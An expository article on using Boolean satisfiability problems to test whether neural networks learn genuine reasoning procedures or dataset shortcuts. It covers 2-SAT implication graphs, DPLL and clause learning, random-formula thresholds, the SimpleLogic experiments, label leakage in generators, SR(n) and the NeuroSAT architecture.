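# Boolean satisfiability as a test of whether neural networks can learn reasoning procedures

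## Satisfiability problems and why researchers train networks on them

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers translate problems from hardware design, software verification and scheduling into this form and run programs called SAT solvers on them, the best of which can handle practical formulas with millions of variables. Machine-learning researchers train neural networks on SAT formulas, or give the formulas to existing language models, to find out whether a network can learn a method of reasoning from examples. SAT is useful for this because people already know the right answers to these problems and several correct methods for reaching them, so researchers can check a network's answers, and sometimes its inner workings, against them. An early example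 is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained on yes-or-no labels alone in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. It performed much worse than an ordinary solver.

### Formulas and witnesses

A variable in such a formula is a letter that stands for true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so the variable a has two literals, a and "not a". A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true when at least one of them is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and", so it is true only when every clause is true. Every formula of propositional logic has an equivalent in CNF, which is the form solvers generally work on.

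An assignment gives each variable a value. An assignment that makes the formula true is called a witness because it proves that the formula is satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula has no witness.

Four clauses will serve as the running example:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c)

If a is false, (a or b) requires b to be true, while (a or not b) requires b to be false. If a is true, (not a or c) requires c to be true, while (not a or not c) requires c to be false. Neither value of a works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

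Changing the last literal from "not c" to "c" makes the formula satisfiable. The clause (not a or c) then appears twice, and making a and c true satisfies every clause, whatever the value of b. Two of the eight possible assignments are witnesses. Formulas like these, nearly identical but with opposite answers, form a matched pair.

### The implication graph

The running example belongs to 2-SAT, the version of the problem with two literals in every clause. A two-literal clause amounts to a pair of implications: if one of its literals is false, the other must be true. The implication graph has a point for each literal and an arrow wherever the truth of one literal forces the truth of another. In general, the clause (x or y) contributes an arrow from "not x" to y and an arrow from "not y" to x. For the running example this gives six points and eight arrows:

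- (a or b): from "not a" to b, and from "not b" to a
- (a or not b): from "not a" to "not b", and from b to a
- (not a or c): from a to c, and from "not c" to "not a"
- (not a or not c): from a to "not c", and from c to "not a"

The arrows lead from a to c and then to "not a", so a cannot be true. They also lead from "not a" to b and then back to a, so a cannot be false either. In general, a 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the arrows lead from some variable to its negation and back.

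The satisfiable twin lacks the arrows from a to "not c" and from c to "not a". A path still runs from "not a" through b to a, but the only arrow from a goes to c, and no arrow leaves c. A one-way path like this leaves the formula satisfiable but forces every witness to make a true. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, use the same device to generate test formulas. They force a variable x to be true by adding the clauses (x or y) and (x or not y), where y is a new variable.

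A two-way path between a variable and its negation rules out a witness, because either value would force the opposite one. A formula with no such path always has a witness, which can be built in rounds. The proof relies on the arrows coming in mirrored pairs, so that if x leads to y, then "not y" leads to "not x". Each round starts with any variable that has no value yet. At least one of its two literals does not lead to its own negation, and the round makes that literal true, together with everything it leads to. This cannot make both y and "not y" true, because by the mirroring a literal that led to both would also lead to its own negation. The mirroring also prevents a clash with values from earlier rounds. Once every variable has a value, the result is a witness. Good implementations do all this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

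### Guessing, propagating and backtracking

With three literals per clause (3-SAT), there is no such graph to read the answer from, so solvers search for a satisfying assignment. Their basic step is unit propagation. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true, so the solver sets it. This may leave another clause with only one unassigned literal and the rest false, in which case the solver repeats the step.

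Propagation alone often stalls. The classical solver DPLL, which takes its name from Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, then guesses a value for some variable, propagates the consequences, and backtracks if it meets a contradiction. A small 3-SAT formula shows the whole cycle. It consists of the running example with a fourth variable, d, added to each clause, plus one further clause:

(a or b or d), (a or not b or d), (not a or c or d), (not a or not c or d), (not a or b or not d)

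No clause forces a value yet, so DPLL guesses, say, that d is false. Each clause containing d still has two open literals, so there is nothing to propagate, and the solver guesses that a is true. Now (not a or c or d) forces c to be true, which contradicts (not a or not c or d). DPLL takes back its latest guess and tries a false. Then (a or b or d) forces b to be true, which contradicts (a or not b or d). Both values of a have failed, so d cannot be false, and the solver makes it true. The only clause still open is then (not a or b or not d). Guessing that a is true forces b to be true, c can take either value, and the search ends with a witness.

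With d false, the formula reduced to the running example, and DPLL had to try both values of a to find that it was unsatisfiable. In a large formula, a solver may run into the same contradiction thousands of times under different earlier guesses. Modern solvers avoid much of this repetition with clause learning. After the first contradiction above, such a solver works out which settings caused it. It combines (not a or c or d) with (not a or not c or d), drops c, and records the new clause (not a or d). With d false, that clause makes a false by propagation, with no guess. The next contradiction yields the one-literal clause d in the same way, and the solver never tries d false again. Learned clauses also let the solver jump back over several guesses that had nothing to do with the conflict.

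Even small formulas can take a fair amount of work to solve. On formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, Selsam and colleagues found that the standard solver MiniSat needed, on average, over a hundred propagations and almost ten backward jumps.

### Why three literals are harder than two

DPLL works much better on 2-SAT formulas. When one literal of a two-literal clause is false, the other must be true, so propagation leaves every clause it touches either satisfied or contradicted. If a guess propagates without contradiction, the remaining clauses are unchanged from the original formula, so the guess never has to be undone. In 3-SAT, a false literal can leave a clause with two unassigned literals, which forces nothing. These shortened clauses can conflict with one another, as they did when d was false, so a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until many guesses later.

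Complexity theory places 2-SAT in the class P, which contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is the witness. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved SAT NP-complete in 1971, and Leonid Levin did so independently in 1973. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists it as unsolved.

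A satisfiable 3-SAT formula always has a short proof that it is satisfiable, namely an assignment that makes it true, but no known form of proof stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. This difference matters for experiments. In 2-SAT, both answers have short proofs, because an unsatisfiable formula always has a variable with paths to its negation and back in the implication graph, and these paths prove that no assignment satisfies the formula.

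Solving 3-SAT by trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm could reduce the worst-case exponent below some constant fraction of n. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). That exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^0.99 or any other fixed power below one, so the algorithms are far from polynomial. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a more elementary refutation, which Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These results don't affect practical solving. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves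 the Anthropic algorithm but still estimates that, on general 3-SAT, the improved algorithm's proven bound beats the best earlier methods only beyond roughly 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

### Random formulas and clause density

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve. Researchers usually produce hard ones by generating formulas at random. They fix the number of variables N, then pick L clauses with equal probability from all possible clauses of the chosen length. The clause density, L divided by N, is the most important quantity.

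As density rises, random formulas go from nearly always satisfiable to nearly never satisfiable. For large N the change happens abruptly, at a density of 1 for 2-SAT and about 4.26 for 3-SAT. The 2-SAT value has an intuitive explanation. A formula with L clauses has 2L arrows between 2N literals, so each literal leads directly to L/N others on average. Chains of implications tend to die out below a density of 1, but above it they branch and spread through the graph, and soon there is a path from some variable to its negation and back.

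For 3-SAT, a simple count gives an upper bound on the threshold. A given assignment satisfies a random three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of witnesses is 2^N × (7/8)^L. This falls below one at a density of about 5.19, so the threshold cannot be higher. It is in fact lower, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of witnesses keep the average high even when most formulas have none. The figure of 4.26 comes from experiments and more refined calculations.

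Formulas near the threshold are also the hardest for solvers. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran MiniSat on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and recorded the median number of guesses at each density. The median peaked near 4.26 and then fell, a pattern SAT researchers have long known as easy-hard-easy. At low density there are so many witnesses that most guesses lead to one. At high density there are so many clauses that wrong guesses fail quickly. In between, witnesses are scarce or absent, and the solver finds contradictions only deep in the search. At the 2-SAT threshold, the usual answer changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable without a comparable jump in effort, because 2-SAT is in P at every density. Zhang and colleagues then looked for the easy-hard-easy pattern in large language models.

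### What makes SAT a useful test

Satisfiability problems are attractive as training data first because their labels are exact. A solver computes them, so they don't depend on human judgment. Inaccurate labels can be a serious problem in other fields. Zhang and colleagues cite a code model whose F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for detecting software vulnerabilities dropped from 0.68 to 0.03 when researchers tested it on a more accurate dataset.

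Researchers can also generate new examples easily. With 40 variables there are 79,040 different three-literal clauses, and there are more than 10^500 ways to choose 170 of them. A network that does well on newly drawn formulas of that size cannot have memorised them.

A network can be asked for a witness, an assignment that satisfies the formula, as well as a yes or no. Guessing "satisfiable" is right half the time on a balanced test set, but guessing a witness is very unlikely to succeed. A fixed assignment satisfies a random 3-SAT formula of 320 clauses, which is about the satisfiability threshold for 75 variables, with a probability of about 3 in 10^19. Checking a proposed witness takes a single pass through the clauses.

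Researchers can also compare what a network learns with known algorithms. If a network has learned to solve 2-SAT, they can look inside it for something like the implication graph, and if it writes out its steps, they can check them against unit propagation and DPLL. They can also set the difficulty precisely, through the number of variables, the density or the length of the clauses. In 2-SAT, they can also adjust the contradiction that makes a formula unsatisfiable. Es-sebbani and colleagues generate unsatisfiable formulas around a cycle that runs from a literal to its negation and back, and they vary the length of each half. Longer cycles require a solver to follow longer chains of implications, while the question stays the same. The running example is their construction with three variables.

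The symmetries of SAT provide another kind of test. The answer stays the same if we reorder the clauses, reorder the literals within a clause, rename the variables, or swap a variable with its negation throughout the formula. Using only the letters a, b and c, these operations produce 2,304 ways of writing the running example, all of them unsatisfiable. A correct method must give the same answer for every one. If reordering the clauses changes a network's answer, that answer depends at least partly on clause order, which is irrelevant to satisfiability.

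A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit the labels. How much a network has to learn about the symmetries above depends on its design. A graph network passes messages along the edges of a graph. In the version that Selsam and colleagues built, each literal and each clause has a node, edges connect clauses to their literals and literals to their negations, and all the symmetries hold automatically. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reads the formula as a sequence of symbols, and its computation at each position uses information from other positions. This design doesn't guarantee that a reordered formula will get the same answer, so a transformer has to learn the symmetries from its training examples.

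Those examples come from a training distribution, the random process that generates the formulas and determines how often each kind appears. A poorly chosen distribution can undo the advantages of exact labels. For example, if it mixes random 3-SAT formulas that have 3 clauses per variable with others that have 6, and all of them have the same large number of variables, a network can label nearly all of them correctly by counting clauses. Selsam and colleagues warn that it is easy to construct distributions on which crude statistics predict satisfiability perfectly, so they trained NeuroSAT on matched pairs.

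## Learning a procedure versus learning a shortcut

To judge a trained network, researchers need a definition of what it should have learned and tests that it would fail if it only counted clauses.

A procedure is a step-by-step computation that provably gives the correct answer for every formula in its scope. The scope is a class of formulas that can be described without knowing the answers, such as all 2-SAT formulas or all formulas with five variables. The proof must rest on logic alone, not on how often different formulas turn up, so the procedure's correctness extends beyond the training data. For example, searching the implication graph for paths in both directions between a variable and its negation is a procedure for 2-SAT.

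A shortcut predicts the answer from features that correlate with it in the training data but don't determine it. A feature can be anything computable from the formula. If two formulas have the same value for a feature but opposite answers, that feature doesn't determine the answer. For example, the number of clauses doesn't determine satisfiability, because the running example and its satisfiable twin both have four clauses.

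Accuracy alone does not distinguish a learned procedure from a learned shortcut. A shortcut can be right 99% of the time, and a network that carries out a procedure with small numerical errors will sometimes be wrong.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) gives a probabilistic version of the distinction for language models that receive a reward for each correct answer. It splits the input into a causal feature C, which the model needs to derive the answer, a shortcut feature S, and noise. It assumes that in the training data the reward is independent of C given S, so training gives the model no incentive to compute C. That is a strong assumption for SAT. In most datasets, clause counts don't settle whether some formulas are satisfiable, and a network gains by computing something better for those formulas. The strength of the incentive depends on how many such formulas there are.

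### Four borderline rules

A lookup table stores each training formula with its answer. It cannot answer a formula it has not stored, so it is not a procedure for any wider class. But if a class is small enough, a table can cover every formula in it. Three variables allow 12 two-literal clauses with two different variables, and therefore 4,096 sets of clauses, which a network could memorise. Five variables allow 40 such clauses and about 1.1 trillion sets. A perfect score on very small problems is little evidence that a network has learned a procedure unless the researchers kept the test formulas out of training.

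A rule that always answers "satisfiable" is provably right for some classes of formulas. Suppose every clause has three different variables and no variable occurs in more than three clauses. Any k clauses then contain 3k literals, which must involve at least k different variables. By Hall's theorem on matchings, each clause can have a variable of its own, and setting each of these variables to make its clause true satisfies the whole formula. On 3-SAT in general, the rule is a shortcut that relies only on how common satisfiable formulas are. A test set needs both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas of similar kinds to expose this shortcut.

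A truth table for five variables has 32 rows, one for each assignment. A network that checks every row against every clause gives the right answer for any five-variable formula, including those it never saw in training. It fails on six-variable formulas because it has no rows for their assignments. This is a procedure with a narrow scope, and researchers have found something close to it inside a small transformer trained on 2-SAT.

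Local search starts from an arbitrary assignment, picks a false clause, flips one of its variables, and repeats. If every clause becomes true, it has found a satisfying assignment, which proves that the formula is satisfiable. On an unsatisfiable formula it would run forever. Stopping it after a fixed number of steps and answering "unsatisfiable" is a guess, based on long, unsuccessful searches being more common when no satisfying assignment exists. Local search is therefore a procedure for confirming that a formula is satisfiable, but only a shortcut for concluding that it isn't. Some trained networks seem to work this way. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) describes a graph network that behaves like a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, and raises the number of satisfied clauses step by step.

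### What each test can rule out

A network that succeeds on formulas larger than any in its training data cannot be relying only on a lookup table or a statistic tuned to the training sizes, but it could still be using another shortcut. On random 3-SAT, a rule that classifies formulas as unsatisfiable whenever their density is above 4.26 becomes more accurate as formulas grow, because the transition from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes sharper. Failure on larger formulas doesn't settle whether the network learned a procedure or a shortcut either, since the five-variable truth table also fails on them.

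Success at larger sizes is more convincing when the network's design explains it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained a network to sort lists of 16 numbers by insertion sort, which moves each new number leftwards into its place among those already sorted. After every step, they forced each list position's state into one of a fixed set of discrete values. With extra supervision of the algorithm's inner loop, the network sorted lists of 64 and 128 numbers with 100% accuracy, but it failed even at length 16 without that supervision. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, had already used discrete states to prove that the algorithms their networks learned were correct on any input, which testing a finite number of inputs cannot do.

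Researchers can test for shortcuts by keeping the problem the same and changing the process that generates the examples. This exposes shortcuts whose correlation with the answer changes with the generator. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) points to networks that had almost perfect test scores. When researchers changed how they generated the test data, they found that these networks relied on hidden dependencies between the training and test sets. A network can still pass by using a shortcut that also works on the new distribution.

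A satisfying assignment, or witness, proves that a formula is satisfiable, however the network found it. It doesn't show how the network would treat an unsatisfiable formula, and it is weak evidence of the network's method when many assignments would work. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) trained three kinds of network to write satisfying assignments for formulas with at most five variables. All three got at least 87% of ordinary test formulas right, but a random complete assignment would have been right half the time on average. When the researchers withheld certain combinations of operators from training, standard transformers could not apply "not" to an operator they had never seen it combined with, even in the simplest formulas. In 2-SAT, researchers could also require a network to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable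 by giving a path in the implication graph from a variable to its negation and back.

A network that fails the test of stability under the symmetries is relying on irrelevant features. The older dataset that Langedijk and colleagues started from had larger subformulas on one side of each operator than on the other. Networks trained on it lost at least 25% in accuracy on mirrored formulas, although swapping the two sides never changed the meaning. Passing the test proves little by itself, because counting clauses or always answering "satisfiable" would also pass. The test is uninformative for a graph network such as NeuroSAT, whose design guarantees that it passes.

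For networks that work in steps, one test is whether their decisions depend only on the current state. In a backtracking search, whether the solver should continue or turn back depends on the assignments made, their consequences and the alternatives already tried, not on the route that led there. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of identical states with different histories. A standard transformer trained on full search records made different decisions in such pairs, while a version that could not look back at earlier steps made identical ones, as its design ensured. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) reports that removing a network's stored history improved its results on a range of classical algorithms. A network can pass this test and still apply a wrong rule to the current state.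 Researchers also have to define the state properly, which for a solver with clause learning means including the learned clauses.

Researchers can compare a network's internal states with the steps of a known algorithm to find mismatches that correct outputs can hide. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that a standard neural network trained to sort did not follow insertion sort, even though it had received the algorithm's intermediate states as training targets. After each step, they passed the network's internal state to the part that normally produces the final answer. After four steps, this gave a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, while insertion sort finished none of the 64 before step 14.

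A positive match is harder to interpret. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them may be arbitrarily complicated. Such a match is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm, because the mapping itself can perform the computation. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, which assumes that the network stores information linearly. The network may also not follow any single algorithm on the researchers' list, as one follow-up to the SimpleLogic experiments below suggests.

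### SimpleLogic: near-perfect scores without the procedure

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that a network's results on the ordinary test and on new distributions can differ widely. They used BERT, a transformer language model released in 2018, and a class of problems they called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("if smart and cautious, then sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"). The network must determine whether the query follows. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. Its depth, the number of reasoning steps it requires, ranges from 0 to 6.

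SimpleLogic is an easy special case of satisfiability. The rule "if A and B, then C" is the clause (not A or not B or C), and a fact is a clause with one literal. The query Q follows exactly when adding the clause "not Q" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Unit propagation decides every such problem without guessing. Here it amounts to forward chaining, which starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

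Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT could represent this procedure. They set the weights of an n-layer network by hand so that it solves every problem needing at most n − 2 steps. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query. Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining, and the last one also checks whether the query is among the proved facts. The twelve-layer version they built solved all problems up to depth 10, so lack of capacity would not explain a trained BERT's failure on these problems.

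If they had drawn training problems uniformly, over 99.99% would have had 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so they used two other methods. Rule-Priority (RP) sets the number of facts and rules, draws them at random, and then computes the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first sets which adjectives will be true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Each dataset had 560,000 problems, spread evenly over the seven depths. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent at four of those depths. LP* is a variant of LP with more alternative proofs.

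| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The correct procedure is the same in every row, so if a network had learned it, its accuracy would not have collapsed when the generator changed. Mixing the two datasets did not help for long, as the last row shows. The LP-trained network also did worst on RP at depth 2 and better at depth 6, whereas a reasoner that runs out of steps would be expected to do worse as depth increases. The evidence is less clear for the RP-trained network, which stayed above 99% on LP up to depth 2. It may have learned something close to a procedure for short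 proofs and guessed on longer ones.

To explain the failures, the researchers looked for statistics of the problems that predict the answer. Adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, so queries are more likely to be true in problems with many rules. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of RP problems with 80 rules. Queries are also more likely to be true when there are more facts, and less likely when the rules are longer, because more conditions must hold before a longer rule applies.

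They then built a version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. The original RP-trained network scored 88.3% on it at depth 6, down from 95.5% on ordinary RP. The new problems were a subset of the same kind, so the drop indicates that the network had been using the number of rules. Removing this shortcut from the training data helped only partly, as a network trained on the new version scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

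Removing several features at once quickly increases the number of examples that must be discarded. If a share p of the problems with some property have the answer "true", discarding examples until the answers are balanced leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of those problems. Of the RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the researchers would need to generate about 5.5 times as many as they keep. If the average rule length must also fall within a narrow range, p rises to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises the factor to 55.6. There are countless other features, including combinations nobody would think of, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that identifying and removing them all is infeasible.

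This is a good argument against cleaning a dataset by throwing examples away, but a weaker argument that networks cannot learn to reason from data. Every dataset has predictive features, because the answer is itself a function of the problem. A dataset only needs to make the shortcuts less useful, or harder to learn, than the procedure.

### What happened after the SimpleLogic result

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern of failure. They then trained BART, a transformer of similar size that can generate text, to write out a whole proof before its answer. BART still appeared to use the number of rules, and after training on LP it scored 93.9% on LP but 80.6% on RP. In a third system, the network chose only the next rule to apply, and an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the list of facts.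 This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test set. However, its network had a simpler task, because the program kept track of the state and each decision required only the current facts and rules.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, weakened the statistical clues to the answer by pairing each problem with a slightly edited copy that had the opposite answer. For example, they might delete a rule that a proof needed and add a similar rule elsewhere. Adding these copies to RP cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019, and the correlation between the number of times the query appears and the answer from 0.431 to 0.078. The method did not require discarding a huge number of examples, although the researchers note that more complicated features still carried some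 information about the answer.

Training on the edited partners raised the accuracy of networks that answered directly by about 7 percentage points on LP, within the sizes and depths seen in training, when the same network also learned to write out its reasoning steps. Without that extra training, the cleaner data brought no clear gain. The researchers suggest that a network that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing left to learn from once they are gone. Making the networks deeper, from 8 layers to as many as 128, brought direct answers level with written-out reasoning for proofs up to the depth used in training. On longer proofs, writing out the steps still worked better.

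Vompa and Tammet also found signs of two different algorithms in one network. When every rule had a single condition, the answer emerged after about log₂ d layers for a proof of depth d. This fits a method that combines rules, turning "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", which doubles the number of proof steps covered at each layer. With three conditions per rule, the answer took about d layers, which fits forward chaining. They regard this interpretation as tentative.

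*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) later tested large language models on problems similar to SimpleLogic's, up to depth 11, once with ordinary words and once with random strings of characters in their place. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered every problem correctly in both versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% to about 65% when random strings replaced the words, a change that would not affect a correct procedure. Smaller models trained on the task fell from roughly 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on the deepest. Since GPT-5 succeeded, BERT's failure was not a limit of transformers in general. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so its success is closer to that of the step-by-step system than to a correct answer in a single pass.

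Shortcuts in a dataset can still mislead researchers who work with language models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) studied training on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what characters in a story know or believe. On a dataset with shortcuts, reinforcement learning scored 96.1% without written reasoning and 94.3% with it. On datasets without shortcuts, training with written reasoning was consistently best, so anyone relying on the first dataset would have chosen the wrong method.

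### How SAT generators leak labels, and the SR(n) remedy

Random SAT formulas have the same weakness as SimpleLogic, but in the opposite direction. Adding a clause can never make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so density (the ratio of clauses to variables) predicts the answer whenever it varies across the generated formulas.

Fixing the number of clauses removes this leak but not others. A common way to produce satisfiable formulas is to choose a hidden assignment and keep only the random clauses it satisfies. For a three-literal clause, this excludes one of the eight possible patterns of signs, the one in which all three literals are false. Each literal then agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. Near the threshold, a variable occurs about 13 times in a formula, and taking its more frequent sign recovers the hidden value for roughly 70% of variables.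 If the unsatisfiable formulas come from an ordinary random generator, a network can tell the two groups apart by how lopsided each variable's signs are.

Selsam and colleagues designed their generator, SR(n), to avoid such leaks. It produces formulas with n variables in matched pairs:

1. Draw a clause length at random, with an average a little over four. Choose that many different variables and negate each with probability one half.
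2. Add the clause to the formula and ask the solver MiniSat whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it is, draw another clause.
3. When a clause finally makes the formula unsatisfiable, keep that formula as one member of the pair.
4. Flip the sign of one literal in the last clause to obtain the satisfiable partner.

Flipping one literal in the final clause always makes the formula satisfiable again. Before that clause was added, the formula had at least one satisfying assignment. The clause ruled out every such assignment, so all its literals must be false under each of them. Flipping any one of these literals makes the clause true under all the old assignments, so they satisfy the new formula.

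The two formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same number of occurrences of each variable. With 40 variables, they differ only in the sign of one literal among about a thousand. A rule based only on the shared counts must give both formulas the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%. The signs probably still provide a signal, though a weak one among so many literals. Before the flip, the literal was false in every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses. Such literals tend to have the rarer of their variable's two signs, so flipping one should make the satisfiable formula's signs slightly more lopsided on average. If the clauses stay in the order they were generated, the one with the flipped literal is also always last. A graph network does not use clause order as input, but someone training a transformer would need to shuffle the clauses.

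SR(n) removes crude statistical cues, but its distribution is narrow. Changing one literal is enough to switch any of its formulas between satisfiable and unsatisfiable, which is not true of most formulas engineers meet in practice. Networks trained on it, such as NeuroSAT, therefore still need to be tested on other kinds of formula.

### What an efficient generator cannot supply

SR(n) calls a solver after every new clause, about 200 times for a pair with 40 variables. Generating formulas whose answers are known from the way they were built would take much less computation. But *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved that, for hard problems, any generator that efficiently produces correctly labelled examples is sampling from an easier problem.

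Their theorem concerns NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. It applies to any generator that takes random bits, runs in polynomial time, and outputs an example with its correct label. It assumes that NP is different from coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. For SAT, this means assuming that no system of short, quickly checkable proofs covers all unsatisfiable formulas. Most complexity theorists believe this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

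The proof treats the generator's random bits as a certificate. Anyone who has the bits that produced a formula can rerun the generator, confirm that it outputs the same formula, and read off the label, whether "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Because the generator runs in polynomial time, the certificate is short and can be checked quickly. Both answers therefore have short certificates, so SAT restricted to the formulas the generator can produce is in both NP and coNP. If the generator could produce every formula, this would hold for SAT as a whole, and NP would equal coNP.

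A generator can reach every satisfiable SAT formula by choosing a hidden assignment and adding clauses that agree with it, so the formulas it misses must be unsatisfiable. It must miss infinitely many, since anyone could add a finite number to the generator by hand. For example, a generator that makes formulas unsatisfiable by inserting the running example will never produce one whose contradiction is spread over hundreds of clauses. Yehuda and colleagues also studied the database problem of deciding whether the answers to one query always include the answers to another. They showed that common ways of generating data for this problem produce biased datasets and lead people to overestimate a model's accuracy.

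A problem that is "easier" in the theorem's sense can still be hard. For example, a generator can multiply two large secret primes and produce a SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when the product has a factor below some limit. The generator can label the formula with little compute because it has the primes, but a solver without them would have to do something close to factoring the number, which may be very hard. The theorem therefore does not imply that every efficient generator leaves a shortcut for a network to find. It also does not restrict generators for 2-SAT or SimpleLogic, where polynomial-time algorithms can label any example. The leaks in SimpleLogic came from the choice of distribution.

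The theorem does not apply when an exponential-time solver labels the formulas, because the generator then no longer runs in polynomial time. A program that draws arbitrary formulas and runs a complete solver to the end can cover every formula with correct labels, and at 40 variables this takes very little computation. The theorem is about formulas that grow without limit, so it does not restrict a dataset of any fixed size.

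The difficulty returns when researchers want larger formulas. They can stop the solver after a time limit and discard any formula it has not finished. If the limit grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, the generator is efficient again, but every formula it keeps has a short certificate, the record of the solver's run, and the hardest unsatisfiable formulas drop out of the data. If researchers set no limit, they can label only formulas small enough for the solver to finish, and a network trained on those labels has to generalise to larger ones. Researchers can also train without labels, by rewarding a network whenever it finds a satisfying assignment. This works at any size, but the network never receives a reward on an unsatisfiable formula, so it gets no direct training in recognising one.

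## NeuroSAT: a search learned from yes-or-no labels

Selsam and colleagues presented NeuroSAT at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. They trained the network with one yes-or-no label per formula, indicating whether it was satisfiable, and never showed it a witness or a solver's steps. They could still read a witness from the network's internal state for most of the satisfiable formulas in their main test.

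### How the network works

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, NeuroSAT's graph has 2n literal nodes and m clause nodes. Every node has a vector of 128 numbers, which the network updates in rounds. All literals start with the same learned vector, and all clauses start with another learned vector.

Each round has two stages:

1. A small neural network turns each literal's vector into a message, which goes to every clause containing that literal. Each clause adds up its incoming messages and updates its vector.
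2. A second small network turns each clause's vector into a message, which goes back to the clause's literals. Each literal adds up its incoming messages, combines the sum with the current vector of its negation, and updates its own vector.

The update rules are LSTMs, networks with a memory that carries over from one round to the next. Let L and C be tables of the literal and clause vectors, and let M be a table with a 1 wherever a literal occurs in a clause. Flip(L) swaps each literal's row with the row of its negation. Leaving out the LSTMs' memories, a round consists of these two updates:

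- C ← C_update(Mᵀ · L_message(L))
- L ← L_update(Flip(L), M · C_message(C))

After the last round, another small network converts each literal's vector into a number, called its vote. A positive average vote means "satisfiable" and a negative one "unsatisfiable". Training compares this average with the correct label and adjusts every part of NeuroSAT to reduce the error.

This design builds in all the symmetries of SAT. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the clauses, or of the literals within a clause, cannot affect the answer. Every literal goes through the same networks, so renaming the variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula, cannot affect the answer either. The number of trained parameters doesn't depend on the size of the formula, so the same network can run on any formula for any number of rounds.

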